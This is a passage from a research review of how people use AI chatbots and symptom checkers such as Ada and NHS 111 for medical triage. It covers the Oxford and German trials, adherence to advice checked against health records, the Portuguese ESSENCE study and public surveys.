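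Participants also left out relevant conditions that the chatbot had suggested. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, but only about a third of the final answers contained one. So around half of the participants who had seen a relevant condition didn't write it down. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were relevant. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have given 34%, so participants could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones.

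The transcripts show other problems. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. Twice, a model started with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones when the user gave more detail. In one conversation, a model advised a participant in Britain to call part of an American phone number and also "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency line. Other conversations went well. In one about the kidney stone scenario, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, but the user steered it to the right answer.

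Poor descriptions may not account for all of the drop from 95% to about 69%. When the researchers questioned the models directly, they asked for all the relevant conditions and counted an answer as correct if any one of them matched. A participant who asks only what to do about a headache may get sensible advice without any list of conditions. This would make the models look worse in conversation than they were, though it can't explain why users passed over the conditions they did see.

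### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed this

Developers often report how well their models do on medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 exam questions from the MedQA collection about the same conditions as their scenarios. The models mostly reached the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were almost unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

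An exam question contains the facts a candidate needs, usually in medical language, and offers a few answers to choose from. It tests whether the model knows the medicine, but not whether the model would get those facts from a worried person or whether that person would understand the answer. The lack of any relation is also less certain than it looks, because the exam scores are rough for conditions with very few questions (6 for tinnitus and 10 for the brain haemorrhage).

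Simulated patients were a poor guide to how real participants performed, even though they also hold a conversation. The Oxford team gave GPT-4o a scenario, told it to behave like a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult another model. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients chose the right triage level 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, both well above the real participants. Their scores for a scenario only weakly predicted people's triage choices and did not predict the conditions people named.

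The simulated patients were also far too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right triage level or none did. Real participants with the same scenario and the same chatbot disagreed with each other because they noticed different things and asked different questions. A language model told to forget its medical knowledge probably still mentions the details that matter, since it has learned which details usually appear in descriptions of an illness. Better simulations may be possible. Kopka (2026) lists the quality of such simulations among the open questions in *Vergleich von Ersteinschätzungssystemen*, a talk at a German conference on urgent care.

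### A trial of Ada and ChatGPT

In March 2024, a few months before the Oxford trial, Kopka and colleagues ran an experiment with 600 people in Germany. Each participant read one of the 27 patient-written cases in the RepVig project's shortened set and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. Participants then saw advice on the case from either Ada or ChatGPT, assigned at random, and chose again.

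Participants in this trial saw only the finished results and did not type in any symptoms themselves, which removes one of the two main losses in the Oxford trial. The researchers had pasted each case into ChatGPT with a standard question about its urgency. For Ada, three members of the team had entered each case separately, and the researchers used the result that most of them got.

Triage accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% among people who saw Ada's result, and went from 54.8% to 54.2% among those who saw ChatGPT's. Comparing the groups also addresses the weakness in the survey by Levine and Mehrotra, because if a second look at the case were enough to improve people's answers, the ChatGPT group would have improved too.

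| Cases | Ada: before | Ada: after | ChatGPT: before | ChatGPT: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 64% | 82% | 68% | 91% |
| Non-emergency | 83% | 83% | 84% | 86% |
| Self-care | 13% | 37% | 16% | 8% |
| All | 53% | 65% | 55% | 54% |

The percentages imply that Ada's group gained 34 correct answers, 29 of them on self-care cases, four on emergencies and one on the rest. ChatGPT's group gained five on emergencies and three on non-emergency cases, but lost ten on self-care. Only about 22 people in each group had an emergency case, so both rises there could be due to chance, but they give no sign that either tool made people careless.

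Answering "see a doctor" for every case would have scored 52%, and participants did only slightly better than that before seeing any advice. They recognised about one in seven of the cases that didn't need a doctor. Ada could help because it sometimes told people they could stay at home. ChatGPT probably couldn't help, because Kopka and colleagues had found when they built the set of cases that language models of that period recommended a doctor for nearly all of them.

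The improvement may not extend to symptom checkers in general. Kopka and colleagues chose Ada because it had been among the best in earlier tests, and it gave the right advice for 19 of the 27 cases. A tool from the lower half of the audits might have made people's decisions worse. Ada's users would also have to answer its questions themselves, and the Imperial College study of Healthily showed how much the advice can depend on who answers them. The 11-point increase is therefore probably close to the most that a symptom checker of this quality could achieve with these cases.

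### What people did with the advice

Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people who thought aloud while using Ada or ChatGPT themselves. The participants were friends, relatives and acquaintances of the interviewers, and most had a university degree, so the interviews can show how people reason but not how common each way of reasoning is.

People who felt sure about the symptoms saw no need for a tool. They often relied on an earlier episode, their own or somebody else's, and did what had worked then. Those who were less sure used the tool to learn about possible causes and narrow them down, but made the decision themselves. They readily accepted advice that fitted what they already believed.

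When the advice didn't fit, or when there was too much of it, many participants chose more urgent care. One had been fairly certain that a case wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possible diagnoses first. Another saw so many possible causes that going to a doctor quickly seemed the only way to avoid going "crazy". This is a reasonable response to confusion, and it suggests that a long list of serious possibilities can prompt people to see a doctor even if the text recommends something milder. In the trial, 13% of the ChatGPT group chose more urgent care after reading the advice and 4% chose less urgent care. In the Ada group, 11% chose more urgent care and 16% chose less urgent care.

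Participants also liked that Ada showed how many people out of 10 or 100 with such symptoms had a condition, and they missed this in ChatGPT. Some distrusted ChatGPT because they didn't know where its information came from, while others trusted it because the reply dealt with their own situation and felt like talking to a person. Participants ignored answers that sounded like a general leaflet.

A tool that is right most of the time can still change few decisions. In the trial, 73% of the Ada group and 83% of the ChatGPT group stayed with the level they had first chosen, close to the 87% who did so after an internet search.

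### Where the two trials agree and part

In both trials, access to a chatbot did not change triage accuracy, but the causes seem to differ. The German participants received advice based on the complete case, so the problem was either the advice itself, which directed nearly everyone to a doctor, or the way participants responded to it. In the Oxford trial, the chatbots often had incomplete information about the case, and users often missed the useful part of the reply.

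The direction of the errors also differs. Participants in the Oxford trial tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had, with or without a chatbot, while the German participants sent too many mild cases to a doctor. The mix of cases may explain this difference. About 40% of the German participants had a self-care case and only 7% an emergency, so most of the mistakes they could make were overcautious. The Oxford scenarios included a brain haemorrhage and a blood clot in the lung, which gave participants more chance to underestimate the urgency. The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable, because the Oxford scale had five levels and the German one three.

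The clearest disagreement between the trials is that only one found a tool that helped. It would be premature to conclude from this that people do better with a symptom checker than with a chatbot, because the Oxford trial didn't include a symptom checker and the German trial didn't let anyone use one. A symptom checker's fixed questions might have drawn out details that participants in the Oxford trial left out, such as the sudden start of the headache, but people might also have answered the questions badly.

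### Trust in wrong advice

People benefit most from a tool when they follow its good advice and ignore its bad advice, but several experiments suggest that they find this hard.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) asked laypeople to judge answers to medical questions without telling them the source. Participants couldn't reliably distinguish doctors' answers from an AI's. They rated even low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors', and said they would be willing to act on them. This stated willingness is weak evidence of what they would do when ill, because they were reading about somebody else's question and risked nothing by agreeing. Their failure to notice the errors is more troubling, because being ill wouldn't give them the medical knowledge to spot them.

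In the Oxford trial, a few participants explained their choices by how the chatbot came across. One wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another participant held back a symptom to check the model's suggestions against it later. The trial also suggests that user satisfaction is poor evidence that a chatbot works. People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had named fewer relevant conditions and made no better triage decisions.

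Medical training helps but doesn't solve the problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions about cases with and without a language model, and their accuracy rose from 71% to 83% with it. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's answer 64% of the time when it was right, but those who had been right gave up their correct answer 35% of the time when the model was wrong.

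Citations made the physicians more willing to follow the model, whether it was right or wrong. When they thought a cited source supported the model's answer, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without such support, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. However, the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so some may have approved of the source because they already found the answer convincing. Laypeople, who are less able to check a medical paper, would presumably do no better.

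### Warnings

Warnings are one possible remedy for excessive trust in chatbots, and most chatbots already carry a line saying that AI can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more detailed warnings work better, in an experiment with 500 American adults. One group saw only the usual line. The other four saw a series of cards, each describing a risk of language models and giving an example of a bad answer to a health question. The cards differed between groups in whether they presented the risks in general terms or as risks to health, and in whether they explained how the models produce such errors.

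The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones did. The effect of the explanations was too small to be sure of. Participants became less willing to follow the models' advice and to share personal details. They also became less likely to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, though they still preferred a chatbot for company when lonely.

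People's average confidence about deciding when to rely on AI was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues had hoped the cards would also raise this confidence. Confidence was higher with the cards among people who knew more about AI, and lower among those who don't enjoy thinking hard about problems. This suggests that warnings can make some people more cautious without giving them a way to decide.

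More importantly, participants all read the same five prepared conversations, and none had to choose a triage level or detect a wrong answer. Less trust is an improvement only when the answers are bad. Someone who becomes equally suspicious of everything may reject a correct instruction to go to hospital, yet their lower trust would count as a success in this experiment. The measurements also came directly after the cards, so they do not show what happens when a regular user sees the same warning hundreds of times.

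*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) did measure decisions, though in an artificial task in which 175 students played clinicians and decided from the colours of cells whether tissue samples showed an invented disease. Warning them about AI errors made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. This shows that a warning can affect judgement, but because the students had no experience with the disease and no symptoms of their own, it gives little idea of how much a warning would help someone like Marta.

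### The Berlin trial with real patients

*Impact of a Symptom Checker App on Patient-Physician Interaction* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in people with real symptoms. Between April 2022 and January 2023, staff at two Berlin emergency departments and an out-of-hours practice recruited adults who had come on their own initiative with problems that were not very urgent. Participants were randomly assigned either to use Ada on a tablet before seeing the doctor or to see the doctor without using it. If a patient had used Ada, the doctor could look at a printout of the result.

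The main outcome was patients' satisfaction with the doctor, on a scale from 0 to 100. It averaged 78.5 among the 173 patients with Ada and 80.8 among the 190 without it. The estimated difference was −2.4 points (95% confidence interval −6.3 to 1.1). Schmieding and colleagues had decided in advance that a difference of 5 points would matter, so the trial practically rules out a worthwhile benefit, but a small but relevant loss remains possible. The groups also didn't differ noticeably in anxiety, and doctors in both reported that almost no patient had questioned their authority.

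The patients' impression was more favourable. Of those who had used Ada, 40% thought it had improved the conversation with the doctor and 2% thought the conversation had been worse for it. Without a comparison group, one would have concluded from these answers that Ada helped. In Oxford, people's impression of GPT-4o was also more favourable than its effect on them.

The trial is useful evidence against the fear that symptom checkers make patients anxious or difficult. Like the earlier waiting-room studies, it can't show whether a tool changes the decision to seek care. It also excluded people who had consulted a symptom checker before coming, who are the people whose decision a tool might have influenced.

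### What the age of the models limits

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Oxford or the German trial with models from 2025 or 2026, and the debate still relies on the old results. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, written in November for the British organisation Patient Safety Learning, Flashman (2026) uses the Oxford trial to argue that the public needs to learn how to use these tools.

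The figures for the models alone are certainly out of date. GPT-4o chose the right triage level for 65% of the scenarios, and current models would very likely do better. This matters most for triage, where the quality of the advice limited how well users could do. It also matters for the German result, since a chatbot that recommended self-care might help people as Ada did. The 2026 audits give little reason to expect this yet, because over-triage of mild cases was still common.

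The losses between user and chatbot depend less on medical knowledge. Even with a better model, people can forget to say when their headache began. The model could ask them, but the recent models that Hua and colleagues tested seldom asked a question before answering when they should have. Incomplete descriptions are therefore probably a smaller problem than before, but still a problem. It is harder to guess whether people are now better at picking out the important part of a reply. Newer models may offer fewer wrong suggestions to choose from, but they may also write longer answers and make errors that sound more convincing.

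Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance and leave open whether progress on medical tests will carry over to real users. Their comparison group used "the sources people normally use", which in 2024 mostly meant web pages written by humans, because few search results came with an AI summary. A repeat today would partly compare one AI system with another, so a finding of no difference would be much harder to interpret.

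### What invented illness and paid participants leave out

Using an invented illness affects how participants describe symptoms most of all, because they know only what the scenario contains. If the chatbot asks whether pressing on the calf makes it hurt more, a real patient can press and find out, but a participant has to guess or ignore the question. Real patients might therefore give better answers than the transcripts suggest, though they might also give worse ones, because they don't have a page that lists the relevant symptoms in plain English, including the embarrassing ones.

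The experiments also lack the fear and pain of real illness. Bean and colleagues point out that their participants felt none of the stress of a possibly life-threatening symptom. A frightened person may read more carefully, or stop at the first alarming word. The interviews show confused people choosing more urgent care, but some would probably choose differently if they faced a real bill or a night in a waiting room.

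The payment gave participants a reason to finish quickly. The Oxford participants got £2.25 whatever they answered. The German participants got €0.53 for about four minutes and another €0.06 if their final decision was right. Someone with a real lump or a sick child has much stronger reasons to ask a second question, and may return to the conversation the next day when the symptoms have changed, which neither trial allowed.

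The participants weren't typical patients either. In the German trial they were 31 years old on average, more than half had a degree, and most had tried a language model before. The Oxford team matched its groups to the British population demographically, but could recruit only people who take part in online studies. Both trials also gave the tool to everyone in a group, whereas the interviews showed that outside a trial, people who feel certain about their symptoms don't open a chatbot. Those who do are unsure, and they may be easier to influence than the average participant, whether the advice is good or bad.

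Finally, choosing "urgent primary care" from a list takes a second and commits participants to nothing. They report what they would do about hypothetical symptoms, without having to ring a surgery or tell an employer.

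## What users did after receiving advice

Real users of symptom checkers also state plans they may not follow, and for years researchers had little other evidence of what users did. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, a 2019 systematic review, included only two studies that reported whether users followed the advice or intended to. In one of them, 35 users of a Dutch triage website answered a follow-up survey, and 20 said they had followed the website's advice. Since then, several teams have linked the advice to users' health records. Their results show that people often don't do what they said they would, and that this isn't always a mistake.

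### Plans before and after the advice

*Association of Use of Online Symptom Checkers With Patients’ Plans* (Winn, Somai and colleagues, 2019) analysed 158,083 sessions from 2018 with Buoy, a free American symptom checker that interviews users in a chat window. Buoy asked users what care they intended to seek, once before the interview and once after the advice. The share who were unsure fell from 34% to 21%. In sessions with a definite plan both times, 65% of the plans stayed the same, 32% became less urgent and 4% became more urgent.

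This suggests that the tool mostly steers people towards less care, but some of the shift may come from the questionnaire. Buoy offered self-treatment and "watch and wait" as answers only the second time it asked. If Marta had wanted to rest her calf for a few days, she would have had to answer "primary care" or say she was uncertain the first time. Switching from "primary care" to "watch and wait" would then have counted as a drop in urgency, even though she hadn't changed her mind. The sample may also be unusual, since users gave both answers in only 12% of sessions.

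People in a waiting room reported a smaller effect. For *Patients’ Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment* (2020), Miller and colleagues, three of them from Ada's maker, had 523 patients at a London GP practice try Ada before their appointment. Of those who answered the question, 86% said that using it would have made no difference to where they sought care, and 13% said they would have chosen something less intensive, such as a pharmacy or a later appointment. Less intensive care was the choice of 22% of patients aged 18 to 24, but none of the 28 patients aged 70 or over. The patients had already travelled to the surgery, and an Ada employee had invited them to take part, so both overall percentages would probably be different for people at home.

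### Plans checked against records

*Digital self-triage*, a study that Pairon, Verhoeven and Philips presented to the European General Practice Research Network, compared what users planned to do with what they did. The researchers put a triage tool on the website of a general practice cooperative and matched its logs to anonymous records of unplanned care. Users had followed the advice in 67.3% of the 398 matched cases. Among those who received non-urgent advice, 77% followed it. This is surprisingly high, because 97% of the users who filled in a questionnaire had believed beforehand that they needed a doctor.

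Ninety-nine people answered that questionnaire. After reading the advice, 88.9% said they intended to follow it, but in 26.8% of the cases the researchers could observe, people did not do what they had said they would. If people who meant to follow the advice changed their plans as often as everyone else, about 65% of all users would have followed it as intended, which is close to the 67.3% in the records. Using the questionnaire alone would have overestimated adherence by about 20 percentage points.

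The study was a small proof of concept, and the results so far come from a conference abstract. Matching anonymous records by algorithm can also link records from different people, which would make users look less consistent than they were. But the gap is too wide for bad matches to explain all of it, and larger studies have found wider gaps.

A study from Massachusetts seems to show much higher adherence, at least to advice to seek more urgent care. Gellert, Garber and colleagues examined 8,088 uses of Infermedica's symptom checker in a large medical group's patient portal (*Using AI-based virtual triage to improve acuity-level alignment of patient care seeking*, 2024). The tool recorded what patients intended to do, and health records showed what care they then received. According to the paper, 96.2% of patients advised to seek more urgent care than they had planned did so, as did 53.5%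 of those advised to seek less urgent care.

These rates are inconsistent with the paper's own totals. Before using the tool, 5,475 patients had intended something other than what it went on to advise, and 2,830 of them (52%) changed course in line with the advice. That overall rate should fall between 53.5% and 96.2%, but it is lower than both. The two rates cover only 3,596 patients, and most of the patients left out didn't follow the advice. If the tool had advised all of those people to seek more care, the 96.2% would fall to about 49%. The 52% is the safer figure. Most of the paper's authors work for Infermedica. The study also had no control group, and some of these patients would have changed their plans without the tool.

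### Adherence to NHS 111 advice

The largest datasets come from the telephone version of NHS 111, where call handlers without clinical training work through questions on a screen and pass on the software's advice. Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues (2022), in *To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, linked London calls to urgent care records. They counted callers as following the advice if their next recorded contact with a service matched it. Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, examined 3.6 million calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber and checked who went to an emergency department within 48 hours.

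| Advice | London: next recorded contact matched the advice | Yorkshire and the Humber: went to an emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 67% | 70% |
| Go to an emergency department | 43% | 69% |
| See a GP or another community service | 35% | 9% |
| Self-care | 81% | 18% |

Overall, London callers followed the advice in 49% of cases. This figure is probably too low, because the London records cover out-of-hours GPs but not daytime GP appointments. A caller who was told to see a GP and did so the next morning was counted as ignoring the advice. The same gap inflates adherence to self-care advice, because a caller who was told to stay at home but saw a GP the next morning was counted as following it. Excluding callers who were told to use primary care raises overall adherence to 67%. About two thirds of the call records didn't include the advice given, and nobody knows whether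 those callers behaved differently.

Different definitions could explain most of the gap between the two studies in how many people followed advice to go to an emergency department. In London, 22% of callers with this advice first went to an out-of-hours GP, a walk-in centre or a minor injuries unit. Any who then went on to an emergency department would have counted as following the advice in Yorkshire but not in London. If all of them went on to one, the London figure would be about 64%.

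Even on the higher figure, nearly a third of people told to go to an emergency department didn't go within two days. In London, 34% of callers given this advice had no recorded contact with any urgent service. Some will have recovered or seen their own GP, while others may have stayed at home with a serious illness. The records don't show which callers were in which group.

People who went to hospital against the advice often had good reason to. In Yorkshire, 289,748 callers went to an emergency department although the service had recommended self-care or primary care. Hospitals admitted 37% of them, compared with 16% of callers who went because the service had told them to. The researchers classed 12% of the visits made against advice as non-urgent, compared with 17% of the visits the service had recommended. Hospitals admitted nearly 60% of the callers aged 75 or over who went after receiving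 self-care advice.

The service was not necessarily wrong in all of these cases, because some callers will have got worse after the call and the self-care group includes people who hung up before they received any advice. Those who hung up probably explain why 18% of the self-care group went to an emergency department in Yorkshire, half of them within about an hour, while only 5% did so as their next step in London. But 106,207 admissions after low-urgency advice are too many to dismiss. If these callers had followed the advice, adherence would have been higher, but some of them would have come to harm.

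Less is known about the online version of NHS 111. *Impact of NHS 111 Online on the NHS 111 telephone service* (Turner, Knowles and colleagues, 2021) compared surveys of the two services. Among online users, 67.5% said they had followed the advice, while 88% of telephone callers said they had followed it fully. Some of the gap may come from the surveys, which reached different people and offered different answers. Callers could say they had followed the advice partly, while online users could answer only yes or no. Response rates were also low, at 12–13% of the callers who received a questionnaire and well under 1% of online users. A voice may also be more persuasive than a web page, and the type of adviser may matter, since Lewis (2025), who also led the Yorkshire study, notes that adults follow NHS 111 advice more often when it comes from someone with clinical training.

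Of the 1,169 online users who had not followed the advice, 27% wanted to see whether their symptoms changed, 26% didn't want to waste anyone's time, and 24% had been unable to follow it. Only 15% disagreed with it, and 4% hadn't understood it. In written comments, most of those who had been unable to follow the advice said they couldn't get into the recommended service, usually a GP surgery, so better wording would not have helped them.

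These survey figures combine all levels of advice. The few online results broken down by level suggest that users are most reluctant to follow advice to seek emergency care. According to the 2019 review, users in the first trials of NHS 111 online who were told to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department tended to say they would see a GP instead. *Examining GP online consultation in a primary care setting in east midlands* followed 189 patients who had consulted a British practice online. Of the 40 told to seek urgent or emergency care, 16 did, compared with 43 of the 67 told to see a GP without urgency. Both sources are small, but their results are consistent with the London records.

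Such reluctance would matter a good deal because online triage often gives emergency advice. *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service* reports that, of 661,987 online sessions in April 2024, about 10% ended with advice to get an ambulance, 11% with advice to get emergency treatment, and only 8% with self-care. In the earlier survey by Turner and colleagues, 7% of online users said they had gone to an emergency department in the following week, and 1% said they had contacted the ambulance service. The comparison is rough because the years and samples differ, but it could mean that many users treat the advice as too cautious. Users who do this will avoid many unnecessary trips to hospital but will occasionally miss a necessary one.

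### The ESSENCE study in Portugal

The most detailed account of what symptom checker users did after receiving advice is *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026), which reports on the ESSENCE study in Portugal. The study followed adults who used Ada in the app of CUF, the country's largest private healthcare network, between November 2023 and October 2024.

Before Ada's interview and again after reading its report, participants said what care they planned to seek. The app showed them links to services such as a video consultation or a same-day appointment only after they gave the second answer, so that answer could reflect the advice but not the links. The researchers searched CUF's records for any visit in the next 14 days and emailed a survey to participants who had made none.

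The study enrolled 1,470 people, and the researchers found out what 721 of them did. The table first shows plans before and after the advice for everyone who answered both questions. It then shows plans and actions for the 717 people who answered the first question and whose actions are known.

| Level of care | Planned before advice (1,338 people) | Planned after advice (same 1,338) | Planned before advice (717 people) | Actually did (same 717) |
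|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 53.0% | 57.3% | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Primary care | 17.8% | 19.7% | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Emergency care | 9.4% | 10.8% | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Home or pharmacist | 7.2% | 7.2% | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Not sure | 12.6% | 5.0% | 13.0% | – |

A third of the participants gave a different answer after reading the advice, close to the 27% who changed their choice after seeing Ada's result in the German experiment with invented cases. Only 41% of participants did what they had first planned, and 45% did what they planned after reading the advice. The second figure is higher because fewer people answered "I'm not sure" after the advice, so more had a plan to carry out. Among those with a definite plan, 47% carried it out, whether they had made it before or after the advice.

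The largest change was from specialists to primary care, and it came after the app had offered people appointments. Straight after reading Ada's advice, slightly more people planned to see a specialist than before, although Ada had recommended primary care to about three quarters of participants. Cotte and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the app's links, because they don't know which links people opened. They describe the result as the effect of the whole package.

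Without a control group, it is uncertain whether Ada changed people's plans, because some plans would have changed anyway. Many people who plan to see a specialist end up seeing a GP because the specialist has no free appointment that week. Others feel better or worse within a few days. In-person primary care at CUF also closes from Saturday afternoon until Monday, which leaves a video consultation or the emergency department.

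### Whether the care was appropriate

Three senior CUF doctors read the notes of each visit and decided what level of care the patient had needed, without knowing what Ada had advised or what the patient had planned. All three agreed in 89% of the 385 non-emergency cases. Their review is a strength of the study, because most research on adherence doesn't assess whether the care was right.

By their judgement, 30.0% of plans were appropriate before the advice and 35.3% after it. The share of inappropriate plans stayed at about 59%, so the improvement matches the fall in the number of undecided people. Later, 64.4% of people had actually gone to the appropriate level of care. The paper's main result is this rise from about 30% to 64%, but only about five percentage points of it had appeared by the time people finished reading the advice. The rest came after the app had shown the booking links,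 during two weeks in which participants could also get better, get worse or fail to find an appointment.

The 64.4% also applies to a narrow group. The doctors judged emergency visits separately, by different criteria, and couldn't judge the 50 people who stayed at home because they had no notes to read. Cotte and colleagues point out that many of these 50 probably made the right choice, so leaving them out may make people's behaviour look worse than it was. Leaving them out also makes the original plans look worse. The comparison excludes people who correctly planned to rest at home and did, but includes those who planned to rest at home and then saw a GP, whose plans the doctors usually considered wrong. The 30% is therefore not the share of all users who started with a sensible plan.

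Ada's advice was right in 77% of these cases, which is better than most audits with written cases would predict. But after the researchers adjusted for people's plans, age and sex, those who received appropriate advice were not clearly more likely to get appropriate care. The best predictor of appropriate care was having an appropriate plan after the advice. Cotte and colleagues think this suggests Ada's report helped, because people stated that plan before they saw any links. It may also be that people who understand their symptoms well plan and act sensibly with or without a report.

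### Emergency visits

More participants sought emergency care after using Ada than had planned to beforehand. Of the 717 participants, 96 (13.4%) had planned to seek it and 152 (21.2%) did. Of the 96, 37 chose something else, but 93 others sought emergency care without having planned to. The paper's discussion section nevertheless lists "reduced specialist and emergency visits" among the changes in service use, and its abstract mentions the 37 people who decided against emergency care but omits the 93 who sought it unplanned.

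Most of the 37 users chose well. Doctors could judge 29 of them and thought 27 hadn't needed emergency care. Of the other two, one had pneumonia and one had a suspected wrist fracture. Ada had told both to seek emergency care, but one went to a GP and the other to a specialist.

More emergency visits aren't necessarily a bad result either. The doctors rated 132 of them and considered 95 appropriate, and 54 of those 95 patients hadn't originally planned to go. Ada had recommended emergency care before only 39 of the 132 visits, so its advice doesn't explain most of them. By implication, the other 93 visits followed less urgent advice, and the doctors judged 63 of those appropriate. As in Yorkshire, many people who sought more urgent care than the software advised were right to do so.

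Some of the rise may come from how the study tracked behaviour. A visit to a CUF emergency department always appeared in the records, while someone who stayed at home was counted only if they answered an email. If none of the 749 people with unknown behaviour sought emergency care, about 10% of all participants sought it, compared with the 9% who had planned to. The true change could be close to zero, but the study provides no evidence of a fall.

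Cotte and colleagues also looked for signs of harm. Of 207 people who chose less urgent care than they had planned, 5 later needed an emergency department, while 13 of the 132 who had gone straight to one had to return. This comparison is weak evidence of safety because people who go straight to an emergency department are usually sicker. CUF's records are also missing many hospital admissions, since private hospitals in Portugal ask for a large deposit and patients often go to a public one instead.

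### Who took part in ESSENCE

The app invited 33,746 people to take part. Of these, 20,387 consented, 16,159 completed Ada's interview, 4,812 answered the second question about their plans, and 1,533 shared their report with CUF. Removing duplicates and test cases left 1,470. The 721 people whose behaviour is known are 2% of those invited.

People who dropped out were more likely to plan on home care than those who stayed. Someone who means to stay at home has little reason to share a report with a CUF doctor. At the start, only 7% of participants planned home care, compared with 14% of everyone who completed the interview. After the advice, the share rose to 17% in the wider group but didn't change among participants. The study therefore includes few of the people who might avoid an unnecessary visit, or skip one they need, because of a symptom checker's advice.

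The follow-up survey filled little of this gap. Only 192 of the 941 participants without a recorded visit gave a usable answer, though Cotte and colleagues describe the response rate as high. Fifty of the 192 had stayed at home. If the other 749 had stayed at home at the same rate, the share of home care among all participants would be about 17%, not 7%.

Ada's role also calls for some caution. Six of the eleven authors work for the company, and one of them, Cotte, ran the statistical analysis. A statistician at CUF then checked the methods and results with access to all the raw data, which is more scrutiny than most company studies receive, but CUF isn't neutral because it sells the appointments that the links led to. The German government paid for the research. These checks all missed the contradiction about emergency visits, which favours the product, but readers can find it because the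 paper gives the full figures.

### What chatbot users report

For AI chatbots, the evidence on behaviour comes from surveys and diaries instead of linked records. Estimates of how many people use chatbots for health vary with the question asked, but all are large. OpenAI has said that 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, a figure for ChatGPT as a whole, not for ChatGPT Health. Many health questions to chatbots aren't about a new symptom. Hua and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions.

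KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for health information in the past year. In a Pew Research Center survey the previous October, reported by PBS, about 20% said they get health information from chatbots at least sometimes. In a later poll in May, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

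Many people use chatbots when deciding whether to seek care. In KFF's first poll, 16% of adults had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to see a doctor about a physical problem. They made up more than half of those who had used it for physical health. Among people who had used AI for any health question, 41% said a major reason was that they wanted to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

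Of those who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor. Of those who had asked about their mental health, 42% said they followed up with a professional. Young adults followed up less often. Among all adults aged 18 to 29, 36% had asked AI about their physical health and 21% had asked but not followed up, so well over half of those who asked did not see a doctor afterwards.

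These figures don't measure adherence, because KFF didn't record what the chatbot had advised. A person who asked about a cold and stayed at home may have followed good advice. The figures also don't show that the chatbot replaced a doctor. Among AI users under 30, 38% said a major reason for using it was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, and 29% said they couldn't afford one. Many of them would probably not have seen a doctor anyway, so for them the chatbot's advice is better compared with a web search or no advice.

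KFF's second poll found that 36% of users check what they read on social media with a doctor at least most of the time, but this figure doesn't cover AI advice. The poll also found that 69% of monthly chatbot users were confident that they could tell true health information from false in the answers. This confidence probably exceeds their ability, because laypeople were poor at spotting wrong AI answers in the 2024 experiment on trust.

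Only one of these surveys asked directly whether AI had kept people away from a doctor. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, describe a late-2025 survey of more than 5,500 American adults by Gallup and the non-profit West Health. Of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 59% used it to do research before seeing a doctor and 56% did so after a visit. But 14% said the information or advice had led them to skip a visit in those 30 days.

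Raynes and Maese translate this 14% into 14 million adults, which doesn't fit their other results. According to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), about 66 million adults have ever used AI for health. Even if all of them had done so in the past month, 14% would be about 9 million. That is still a large number of skipped visits, but nobody knows how many of them mattered. For someone with a cold, for example, staying at home is good advice. In the same survey, 11% of recent users said that AI had given them advice they considered unsafe. These reports probably include few of the most dangerous cases, because people who recognise bad advice are less likely to act on it.

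Diaries record how people use chatbots over the course of an illness, which such surveys leave out. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) followed 25 patients with various conditions as they kept diaries of their chatbot use for four weeks, then interviewed them. The patients returned to the chatbots at different stages of an illness rather than asking one question and acting on the answer. They used them to weigh up decisions, prepare for conversations with their doctors, make sense of medical terms and find comfort. The paper describes one patient with a perforated eardrum who used a chatbot at several of these stages.

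When someone uses a chatbot this way, it is hard to tell which advice they followed, because they may have received several versions and discussed some of them with a doctor in between. The study has too few participants to show how often people skip care. The researchers also told all of them at the start that chatbots don't replace professional care, which may have made them more careful than usual.

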